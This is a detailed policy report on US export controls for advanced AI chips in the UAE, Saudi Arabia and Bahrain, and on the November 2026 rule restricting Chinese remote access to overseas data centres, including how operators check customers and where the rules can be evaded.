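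BIS does not normally require a licence to send advanced chips to an A:5 country. If it had only changed the UAE's country group, almost any company in Dubai could have ordered them without one. BIS therefore kept a special licence requirement for the UAE and exempted the recipients it names. A shipment is exempt only if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) and all the end users are on the list and have approval for chips.

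The list also governs access to Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), an exception that lets close allies receive certain military, space and industrial goods without individual licences.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips | Goods under STA | Approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | No date set |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | No date set |
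| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence needed, with a promise of favourable review | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies | Licence needed, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them | Not applicable |

Core42 is G42's cloud business, and MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment company focused on AI. BIS's promise to MGX is weaker than a place on the list because it appears only in the explanatory part of the rule. Morgan Lewis's *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) advises companies to assume that MGX's purchases still need case-by-case review.

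The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations, contractors or grantees. This matters in the UAE, where the state owns many of the largest companies. A defence ministry could buy a cluster without a licence, but it would need further permission before a private contractor could take delivery of the chips or become their end user.

Khazna is a harder case because BIS extends approval to subsidiaries of the eight US companies, but for G42 it names only the parent and G42 Cloud Technology. A firm that ships chips to a Khazna building would therefore have to confirm that Khazna is only the landlord, not the consignee or an end user.

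Other companies can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. Under the 2024 validation programme, a committee that included the Defense and Energy departments reviewed applications. The new procedure is much quicker and leaves out those two departments, which are the most likely to have their own technical view of what a very large cluster could do.

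The listing sets no limit on quantity and requires no particular standard of physical or network security. BIS described the rule as consistent with the May 2025 framework, so the reported quota might remain as an understanding between the governments, but it does not appear in the regulation.

Approval does not override the export rules on forbidden uses and users. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that shipments to Chinese companies and their subsidiaries still need a licence. So do shipments of chips to train AI models for parties headquartered in China, if the exporter knows or has reason to know that the models will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An exporter who asks few questions is less likely to learn this, but ignoring obvious warning signs is not a defence.

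Lawyers and critics have described the change very differently. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, call it a meaningful liberalisation. Morgan Lewis stresses that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the UAE, while Just Security describes "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. They disagree mostly because they focus on different buyers. The armed forces and G42 got almost everything they could have asked for, while the rule did nothing to help an unlisted company in Dubai obtain chips.

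### What happens in April 2027

BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 have not "become U.S. companies" within 270 days of the rule taking effect, they must apply to keep their status. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define the phrase. It could refer to the place of incorporation, the headquarters or the nationality of the majority owners. Under the ultimate-parent test that BIS applies to Chinese buyers, a new American subsidiary of an Abu Dhabi parent would still count as Emirati.

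Under the note attached to the list, the approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no exception for conversion. BIS's explanation of the rule, however, implies that conversion would be enough to keep the approval in force. On a strict reading of the note, even a fully American G42 would need BIS to give notice before that date.

Emirati officials have reportedly promised that US investors will own most of G42. The latest accounts of progress date from September 2026, when Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The Next Web's summary says the options included an American majority shareholder or a new entity in the United States, and that G42 had made no final decision. The company declined to comment. AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital* reports that G42 had also held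 exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors, and that its plans were at an early stage.

Conversion would let BIS move G42 to the part of the list for US companies, where approvals have no end date and cover subsidiaries. If the company were incorporated in the United States, it would probably become a "US person" under the export rules. It could then need a licence to help train a model for a party headquartered in China if it knew the model had a forbidden military purpose, even if no chips moved. American courts and regulators could also demand its records more easily.

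The chips would still be in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirati government could send soldiers into the building whatever its owner's nationality. Taking an American company's property would have worse political consequences, which might deter a seizure but would not slow one down. Conversion is therefore better for catching improper rentals than for lengthening the host's breakout time.

Missing the deadline would not end the arrangement. G42 and Core42 would again need licences for new shipments, and they could apply for them or seek approval again. The rule does not require them to return or switch off the chips they already have. OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati government could continue to import their own chips.

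The deadline may encourage G42 to stockpile chips. It can order any number without a licence until April, and has good reason to take delivery early if it doubts that BIS will renew. The supply of chips and the shortage of finished buildings limit how many it can stockpile, but just after the deadline would still be a good time for an inspector to count the company's chips.

### Which terms outsiders can read

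A published regulation sets out the approved names, the expiry date, the application procedure and the forbidden uses. These terms bind exporters and recipients, and BIS can enforce them.

The conditions on the November 2025 licences were binding too, but the public knows little about them beyond the Commerce Department's description of "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Just Security argues that new shipments no longer carry these conditions, because approved recipients no longer need a licence. The July rule does not address whether the conditions still apply to the chips G42 received earlier.

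Other promises are public only in outline. The 2025 announcement reserved the campus for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, but did not name the providers or specify what would happen if anyone else used the machines. The public learned of the quota and G42's share of it from unnamed sources. Outsiders know Microsoft's assurance agreement mainly from descriptions of it, and the number of chips delivered has not been disclosed.

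The July rule does not mention the common operating picture, although it is the arrangement's most ambitious promise of transparency. G42's licences or private agreements with the US government may require it to build the system. If they do not, its main reason to finish the system is to have a good record when BIS considers its status in 2027. A permanent approval would remove that reason unless BIS first wrote the system into the terms.

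### The critics and the replies

US officials argued over G42's original licences partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new rule ends that debate inside the administration. According to Just Security, the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres were conditions of the export licences, so they ended with the licences.

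This was a strong objection in July, and BIS addressed part of it in November 2026 with its separate rule on remote access. G42 says it has cut its Chinese ties and will let Washington monitor its clusters. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, disputed "inaccurate" commentary on the July decision. G42 would have a good reply if American officials could see reliable information on each tenant. But it has not shown publicly that the system can provide this, and a Chinese customer renting through a front company in a third country might look ordinary on the display.

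Another complaint is that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office. The chip approvals followed months later. Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee have counted at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE and see a possible "pay to play" scheme. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, raised the investment again on the day of the July rule and pointed out that Sheikh Tahnoon is also behind G42 and MGX.

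Helberg rejected the implication in February. He said the United States wants to export AI chips, so it was wrong to assume that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had. That explains why the administration would approve sales in general, but it explains the terms the UAE later received less well, since neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has the same status. Commerce attributes the difference to the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its support during the strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, which is a plausible motive for rewarding an ally. The known facts establish the order of events, and nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

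Just Security also argues that the United States got too little in return, finding no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. The administration can point to the promised investment in American AI infrastructure, and the UAE says it is ahead of schedule on a broader pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, but neither makes the data centres in Abu Dhabi easier to inspect.

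The approval of the Emirati armed forces has drawn less debate than the cryptocurrency deal, though it matters more for breakout time. The same rule removed special restrictions on exports for the country's missile and drone programmes. Commerce defends its trust in the UAE by citing the country's commitment to preventing diversion and its status as a Major Defense Partner, which only India shared when the UAE received it in 2024. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country and works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods.

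These are reasonable safeguards against smugglers, because the Emirati authorities have their own reasons to catch them. They protect much less if the government itself decides to break a limit. Chips that the defence ministry buys are already in the host's possession, so the time the host needs to gain access to them, t(access), is close to zero. The rule also does not limit how many chips the ministry may buy.

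## Saudi Arabia and other hosts: licences granted case by case

A Saudi company or ministry that wants advanced AI chips still needs a US licence. BIS moved the UAE into country group A:5 in July 2026, and *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the UAE was the first Arab country to get that status. Saudi Arabia stayed under the older rules, so its arrangement resembles the one the UAE had before July.

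### A company that belongs to the state

The main Saudi recipient is Humain, which builds data centres and sells computing power. Its owners are the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and the state oil company Aramco, which holds 49 percent according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Whereas G42 is at least legally separate from the Emirati government, Humain's owners answer to the Saudi state. The government could therefore redirect Humain's chips by giving an order as a shareholder, without physically seizing a data centre.

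As in Abu Dhabi, how quickly that order would take effect depends on whether the company's own engineers or an American tenant holds the administrator accounts.

### The approval of November 2025

On 19 November 2025, during a visit to Washington by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the US Commerce Department authorised chip exports to Humain and G42. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* lets each company buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The word "equivalent" makes this a limit on computing power, so Humain should get fewer chips if it buys faster ones. G42's limit is about 126,000 H100-equivalents.

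The licensed amount is much less than Humain wanted. On the day of the approval, Humain announced a three-year plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips. The licence covers about 6 percent of that number, although EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) notes that the plan included sites in the United States as well as Saudi Arabia.

Commerce did not describe the security and reporting requirements it attached to the approval. It said that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still open when it announced the approval. BIS would monitor compliance continuously. The statement does not give an expiry date or specify how often Humain must report, whether American officials may enter the halls, or what happens if Humain misses a requirement.

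Press reports add little about the conditions. Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* reports that people familiar with the approvals declined to describe them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had to meet "very strict conditions" for its licences in the UAE, so BIS is evidently willing to impose such conditions, but Humain's may be different.

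Humain has publicly promised not to buy equipment from Huawei. An inspector can check this fairly easily, but the promise doesn't cover who rents Humain's chips, so Humain could rent American chips to a Chinese customer without breaking it.

The licence's conditions are secret, but it sets a published limit on the computing power Humain can import. The UAE's list of approved entities includes no published limit for G42. When Humain reaches its limit, it must apply again, and BIS can then check what happened to the previous chips.

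### The partnership between the governments

The same visit produced a political agreement. AGSI's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation* quotes an 18 November White House fact sheet about an AI memorandum that would give Saudi Arabia American systems while "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". The next day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership.

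Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement* reproduces the two ministers' statement on the partnership, which covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI applications, infrastructure, training and investment. Saudi Arabia would use its land and energy to build clusters for "local, regional, and global demand", so both governments expected foreign customers. The statement contains no chip quantities, delivery dates or safeguards. Hawkins's sources said the agreements with both Gulf countries include terms against diversion to adversary nations. Those terms may well be serious, but nobody outside the two governments can check them.

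AGSI asked at the time whether the governments had privately agreed a longer schedule of exports, or whether Washington had kept the first allotment small to preserve its leverage. Commerce does not appear to have announced a second approval for Humain in the year since. That fits the second explanation somewhat better, but a simpler possibility is that Humain has not yet needed more chips.

### What Humain has installed

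Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, according to Just Security. The best public measure of what it was running is in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026), which reports that the cloud had 1.1 megawatts in operation in September 2026, more than 90 percent of it in use. One customer, the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, used it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration.

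Humain did not give a chip count, but 1.1 megawatts would support roughly 400 to 500 chips, a little over 1 percent of what Commerce had authorised ten months earlier. This estimate assumes 2.3 to 2.9 kilowatts per chip. The lower figure comes from Humain's later plans, which put about 6,000 chips of the same type in 14 megawatts, and the higher from Just Security's figure of 35,000 GB300s in a 100-megawatt data centre. Humain may have more chips in storage or at sites outside this cloud.

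It also has chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in August that systems built on AMD's MI355X were live and serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". The companies did not give the number of chips in their announcement. It is also unclear whether these chips count towards the 35,000 allowed in November or came under a separate licence, so the number alone would not show how much of that allowance was left.

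Most of the remaining capacity is planned. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced an expansion of up to 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes, citing The National, reports that this consists of 14 megawatts of Blackwell chips and 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. An unnamed US customer would get 50 of the 70 megawatts.

| Capacity in Saudi Arabia | Chips | User | Status |
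|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 MW, Nvidia Blackwell | 400 to 500 (estimate) | Humain's cloud customers | Running in September 2026 |
| AMD MI355X, power undisclosed | Undisclosed | Humain's customers, some of them abroad | Live in August 2026 |
| 14 MW, Nvidia Blackwell | About 6,000 | Probably Humain's cloud | Deployment due to begin in late 2026 |
| 50 MW, Nvidia Vera Rubin | About 15,000 | Unnamed US customer | Target June 2027, subject to final agreements |
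| 20 MW, Nvidia Vera Rubin | About 6,000 | Humain's cloud | Target July or August 2027, subject to final agreements |
| Up to 50 MW at Neom | Unknown | Nebius, a Dutch cloud company | Preliminary agreement; site to open in phases from late 2027 |

The split of the Vera Rubin chips assumes that they are spread evenly over the 70 megawatts.

EconoTimes notes that Humain did not say whether the 84 megawatts add to its earlier targets or count towards them. In September, Humain planned to expand its cloud from 1.1 to 35.1 megawatts by 2027, an increase of 34 megawatts. The October plan also includes 34 megawatts for the cloud, with 14 megawatts of Blackwell chips and 20 of Vera Rubin. The US customer's 50 megawatts were therefore most likely the only new part of the October plan.

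### Whether the October plan fits under the licence

If all 27,000 chips count against the November 2025 approval, and each of the 6,000 Blackwell chips counts as one GB300, the approval has room for another 29,000 GB300-equivalents. The 21,000 Vera Rubin chips would then fit only if each counted as no more than 1.38 GB300s (29,000 divided by 21,000).

A Vera Rubin chip almost certainly counts for more than a Blackwell chip towards the limit in the 2025 approval. The plan allots 3.3 kilowatts to each Vera Rubin chip, 1.43 times the 2.3 kilowatts for each Blackwell, and a new generation normally does more computing for the same power. The whole plan therefore probably needs more than the approval allows.

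If the US customer has its own licence, Humain's licence would cover Humain's own 6,000 Vera Rubin chips even if each counted as nearly five GB300s. The customer's identity and the terms of its licence determine who reports to BIS on more than half of the planned chips. US courts could also reach an American company that owned and ran those chips more easily than they could reach Humain.

### Other tenants, and the limits of the buildings

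*HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*, a Humain release from November 2025, named Elon Musk's company xAI as a partner in a site of at least 500 megawatts. The site's first cluster was to have about 18,000 GB300s and help train future versions of xAI's Grok models. Training frontier models requires many chips linked into one machine, and a government would want to seize such a machine. At Just Security's rate of power per chip, 18,000 GB300s need about 51 megawatts, so this cluster could not have been part of the 1.1-megawatt cloud running in September.

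MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that Humain and its partner DataVolt had begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Neom, the development zone on the Red Sea. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported that Nebius would take up to 50 megawatts there.

So far, buildings and power have probably held Humain back more than the licence has. Its financing also suggests this. In November 2026 the state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend it up to $293 million for chips that would use about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could support a gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies interprets this as a bet that grid connections will become the scarce resource. But Humain may have held back on buildings because it could not be sure of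 getting licences for the chips to fill them.

The order of construction affects breakout time. If a gigawatt of power is ready before most of the chips arrive, the government could start using new or relocated chips quickly, which would shorten t(setup). Keeping the host's breakout time long would then depend more on BIS's limit on chips.

### Will Saudi Arabia stay under licences?

Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same terms as the UAE, and doubts that the United States can favour one partner for long. If BIS agreed, it could remove the Saudi ceiling with a single rule, as it did for G42.

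Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his position in November 2026. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Gulf governments worried his departure would make US officials more reluctant to approve exports. Lawmakers of both parties in Washington were also trying to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the Humain and G42 deals rest on agreements between governments and should survive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts, probably with more attention to checks on how customers use the chips.

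### Data embassies

Saudi Arabia has also proposed "data embassies" in some of its data centres, where foreign governments or companies could keep data under their own law. The proposal is in the draft Global AI Hub Law, which the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, a Saudi regulator, published in April 2025. Despite its name, the draft does not regulate AI. *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated guide by the international law firm CMS, says that the draft has not been enacted.

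Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of hub. It calls the foreign state the "guest country" in the first two and the "designated foreign state" in the third.

| Hub | Who runs it, and for whom | What foreign law governs | What Saudi Arabia keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use | The hub, under an agreement between the two states | The power to end the agreement |
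| Extended | An approved operator, for itself or its subscribers | The operator's services in the hub | Authority over the operator outside the hub, and the power to end the agreement |
| Virtual | A Saudi service provider, for foreign customers | The customer's content | Probably the building, staff and hardware, and the power to end the arrangement |

Only the private hub closely resembles an embassy. According to Bird & Bird's *KSA*, it would have sovereign immunities and privileges. Saudi police would presumably need the guest country's consent to enter, though the agreement between the two states would have to settle this. An extended hub would need agreements with both the operator and the guest country, and its operator might not have the same immunity.

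In a virtual hub, foreign authority would cover only customers' content. According to Pinsent Masons, another law firm, this includes the software, applications and data that customers store or process, and the designated country's courts and public authorities would have exclusive jurisdiction over it. An American court could order the provider to preserve or hand over an American customer's files. Model weights would probably count as content, but the chips would not, so Saudi police could still enter the data hall and a Saudi court could still decide who owned the hardware.

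This distinction weakens Bloomberg's suggestion, relayed by EnterpriseAM, that data embassies could give the United States control over computing power in Saudi Arabia and keep China from using it for military AI. Under the draft, a private hub run by the US government might do that, and an extended hub with an American operator could do so in part. A virtual hub would give American courts power over American customers' files but not over a Chinese customer's, because the law of the customer's home state would apply.

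Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* notes that the Saudi Council of Ministers could also end any agreement under the law to protect the kingdom's safety, national security and sovereignty. According to Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law*, private and extended hubs would keep their privileges for a period set in the agreement between the states, while virtual hubs would get a 120-day transition. A tenant could use that time to delete or move its models.

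The main security benefit of a data embassy would be that the guest country could detect a seizure sooner. A government determined to seize the chips would be unlikely to wait 120 days, but entering an immune building would be an open breach that the guest country would notice at once, whereas a secret order to a state-owned operator might go undetected for weeks. Neither Commerce's statement nor the joint statement on the partnership mentions such hubs, and US export law applies to the chips with or without them.

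### Bahrain and Qatar

American cloud companies also host computing power in smaller countries, usually on terms that are even less public. In Bahrain, Amazon owns and operates its data centres. This should make it harder for the host country to use the computing power secretly than at Humain, because Amazon's staff control the accounts and Amazon has its US business to protect.

Data centres in Bahrain are also exposed to military attack, which export conditions do little about. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres there and in the UAE early in the 2026 war, and Just Security reported in August that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Missiles struck the Bahraini sites again that summer. Chips that are destroyed or have no power add nothing to the host's N. But an attack makes diversion easier to hide, because someone who removed chips from a damaged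 hall could report them as destroyed. It is unclear how many of Amazon's servers in Bahrain contain advanced AI chips.

Qatari partners signed deals with American technology companies in 2025, around the time the Saudi and Emirati plans were announced. Qatar does not have the UAE's A:5 status.

### The hosts compared

The table lists arrangements within a country separately when different companies own or use the chips. "Unknown" means no reliable public figure or term has emerged. Qatar is missing because almost all of its cells would be unknown.

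| Host and arrangement | Licensed chips | Installed chips | Owner | Operator | Main tenant | Published conditions | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: G42, including Stargate UAE | 35,000 GB300-equivalents in November 2025; no licence needed since July 2026 | Unknown in total; none at Stargate UAE in November 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate | Probably G42 | Khazna for the building; OpenAI and Oracle for the machines | OpenAI | Forbidden uses and users; no limit on quantity | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
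| UAE: approved US companies | Number undisclosed in October 2025; no licence needed since July 2026 | Unknown | Varies by site | Varies by site | Unknown | Forbidden uses and users; no limit on quantity | No date set |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain | 35,000 GB300-equivalents | About 400 to 500 Nvidia chips in its cloud in September 2026 (estimate); AMD chips unknown | Probably Humain | Humain | Unknown; the Ministry of Commerce is one customer | Security and reporting requirements, details secret | Unknown |
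| Saudi Arabia: 50 MW for a US customer | Unknown | None; planned for June 2027 | Unknown | Unknown | Unnamed US company | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bahrain: Amazon | Unknown | Unknown; servers reported offline in August 2026 | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon's cloud customers | Unknown | Unknown |

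## Controlling who uses the chips remotely

A tenant can train a model without entering the building or moving any chips, so an inspector who counted the chips before and after the run would find none missing. For example, an engineer in Shenzhen can log in to a cluster in Malaysia, upload code and training data, and start a run. The operator's software divides the work among the chips and saves copies of the model during the run. At the end, the engineer downloads the weights. A trillion weights stored at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry in under half an hour.

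Renting also removes most of the delays in the breakout formula. A tenant gets access as soon as it opens an account, and the operator has already done nearly all the setup. The remaining limit is how much computing power the tenant can rent, so controls on remote use have to restrict who can rent and how much.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. BIS had issued an opinion in 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover such rentals. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the agency took a similar view of software. If foreigners used a program on an American server but could not download it and received no code or controlled technology, BIS did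 not consider this an export.

On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance on Chinese-headquartered firms abroad. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur already needed a licence to buy even one server, but it could still rent large numbers of them from a Malaysian operator.

### The rule of November 2026

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. It uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order on terminology, but covers the same chips.

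A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a company to get a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives certain customers a significant volume of computing power. These customers are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is located. Renting out the computing power does not itself require a licence under the rule. BIS will review applications case by case, so it could still allow some large rentals to Chinese firms.

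The rule also covers chips that are already abroad, because the export regulations treat a change in an item's end use or end user within a country as a transfer. If an operator bought its chips for local customers and later takes on a large Chinese customer, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or the operator, needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. An operator that bought its servers second-hand and has never dealt with BIS could therefore need a licence because of a new customer.

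A company also cannot avoid these restrictions by building the chips into a foreign product. US export rules often exempt foreign-made goods that contain a small share of American content, but BIS does not allow that exemption here if anyone in the supply chain knows of the forbidden use. Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that such use is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

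Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for an operator that plans to expand, but less so for one that already has all the chips it wants.

The rule should also apply to the approved entities in the UAE, which addresses part of Just Security's complaint about G42. G42 would now need a licence to rent a large cluster, but not a small one, to a Chinese company.

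### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show each user. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models. Without the exemption, a Chinese shopping site might have needed a licence to recommend products to customers in Indonesia.

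A company that rents 5,000 chips for recommendations could use the same chips to train a language model during quiet hours, and some of the companies with the largest recommender systems, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, also develop leading Chinese AI models. The operator therefore has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is. This exception is probably the easiest part of the rule to abuse, because a dishonest customer would not have to hide its nationality.

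### What an operator has to find out about a customer

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. The table lists the facts an operator needs and the most likely weaknesses in each check.

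| What the operator must establish | Evidence it can use | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Company registers, tax records, the directors' place of work | The company registers in Singapore, but its managers work in China |
| Ultimate parent | The chain of ownership up to the top company | A register along the chain does not disclose the owners |
| Other owners and controllers | Shareholder lists, loans, major contracts | A nominee holds the shares, or a lender controls the company |
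| Actual user | Resale contracts, login records | A reseller rents the chips to someone else, who logs in through a third country |
| Purpose | The customer's description, compared with its pattern of use | The customer describes a training run as a recommender system |
| Volume | Billing and allocation records | The customer spreads its use over several accounts or operators |

The locations of a company's headquarters and ultimate parent determine whether the licence requirement applies. A Singaporean company with a 30 percent Chinese shareholder may not need a licence if its headquarters and ultimate parent are outside China. The operator still has to investigate that shareholder, because a minority owner who also supplies all the company's revenue may be the real customer.

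Resellers make this harder. BIS rules cover indirect access, so an operator that rents half its building to a cloud company has to consider that company's customers too. But it may have no contract with them and no right to see their records. The obvious remedy is to require each reseller to identify its customers and pass the information up the chain, though the operator must then rely on every company in the chain to be honest.

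The operator also earns money from the customer it is checking. If it asks too many questions, it can lose a tenant worth hundreds of millions of dollars, just as a chip seller can lose a sale. The broad meaning of "knowledge" partly counters this incentive not to ask, but BIS would still have to prove what a foreign company knew or avoided learning.

### What a tenant can do with 12 million TPP

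"Significant" computing power means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or roughly 210 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips by the conversion used earlier for Stargate UAE. Even Humain's small cloud, with an estimated 400 to 500 Blackwell chips in September 2026, could exceed the threshold if it rented about half of them to Chinese firms.

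Dividing 12,000,000 by 16, the bit length commonly used in training, gives a peak speed of 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 40 percent of peak, the chips would perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second. A training run of 10^25 operations would take 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 386 days. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risks.

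Frontier training runs are far larger. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. At the same efficiency, the 253,000 H100-equivalents planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE could perform about 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

| Training run | Operations | Time on chips totalling 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Run at the EU threshold | 10^25 | 1.1 years |
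| Run at the threshold of the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 | 11 years |
| Grok 4, by Epoch AI's estimate | 5 × 10^26 | 53 years |
| 90 days on the first phase of Stargate UAE | 7.8 × 10^26 | 82 years |

So nobody could train a frontier model from scratch on this allowance in a useful amount of time. Training at 8 bits would at best halve these times. If a treaty banned runs above 10^26 operations, one tenant at the threshold would not threaten the ban.

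The allowance is more useful for other work. A company could take a finished model with public weights and train it further for a particular task, such as finding software vulnerabilities. It could also just run the model. A model that uses 100 billion of its weights for each token (a fragment of a word), with two operations per weight, needs 200 billion operations per token. If the chips achieve 10 percent of their peak, they can produce about 375,000 tokens a second, enough for 7,500 AI agents at once, each producing 50 tokens a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to prevent both the training and running of advanced models, but the threshold restricts training much more.

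### Adding up linked data centres

The obvious way to avoid a threshold is to stay just below it at many sites. To prevent this, BIS counts "linked data centres" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two halls with 500 H100s each for the same Chinese customer would count as 1,000 if the operator ran them as one system.

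Ten unrelated operators could still rent 700 H100s each to the same company, giving it 7,000 in total. These would be hard to use for a single large training run, because the chips must constantly exchange data, and connecting the sites closely enough might turn them into linked data centres. But running agents, generating training data or testing many small models requires little communication between sites. A customer that wants thousands of chips for such work could stay below the threshold with each operator, and no single operator would see its total use. BIS could discover the total only by comparing customer records from all ten, and operators below the threshold may not have to submit any records.

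It is also unclear how to count several Chinese customers at one site. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to "an entity" in some places and "companies" in others. An operator with two unrelated Chinese tenants, each using 500 H100s, would be safer adding their totals together. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the aggregation method as key subjects for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

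### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

Under the rule's second main requirement, any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whoever the eventual users are. BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries. The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

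Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if they file the required reports. These reports are due monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption does not cover remote access, so an American cloud company could import 10,000 chips into Malaysia without a licence but would need one to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese firm.

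A Malaysian company that wants to build a data centre has to wait for BIS approval, while an American competitor building the same one only has to report. The difference has a security reason, because US officials can obtain records from an American company more easily, but it also gives American operators a commercial advantage over local ones.

BIS also warned host governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export-control system. It can add the foreign companies involved to the Entity List, which names parties that need a licence to receive some or all goods covered by US export law. A host that ignores a dishonest operator could therefore lose trade in goods unrelated to AI.

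A separate part of the rule applies to chip factories and packaging companies. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centres unless the company handling them can show that they aren't. The new rule gives companies fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. Without this change, a designer barred from buying an Nvidia chip might have hired a foreign factory to make a comparable one.

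### Megaspeed

The most prominent case behind these changes is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. US officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Diverting the chips would have been illegal, but renting them to Chinese companies was not in itself illegal before November 2026. Evidence that Chinese firms used Megaspeed's chips therefore does not prove smuggling.

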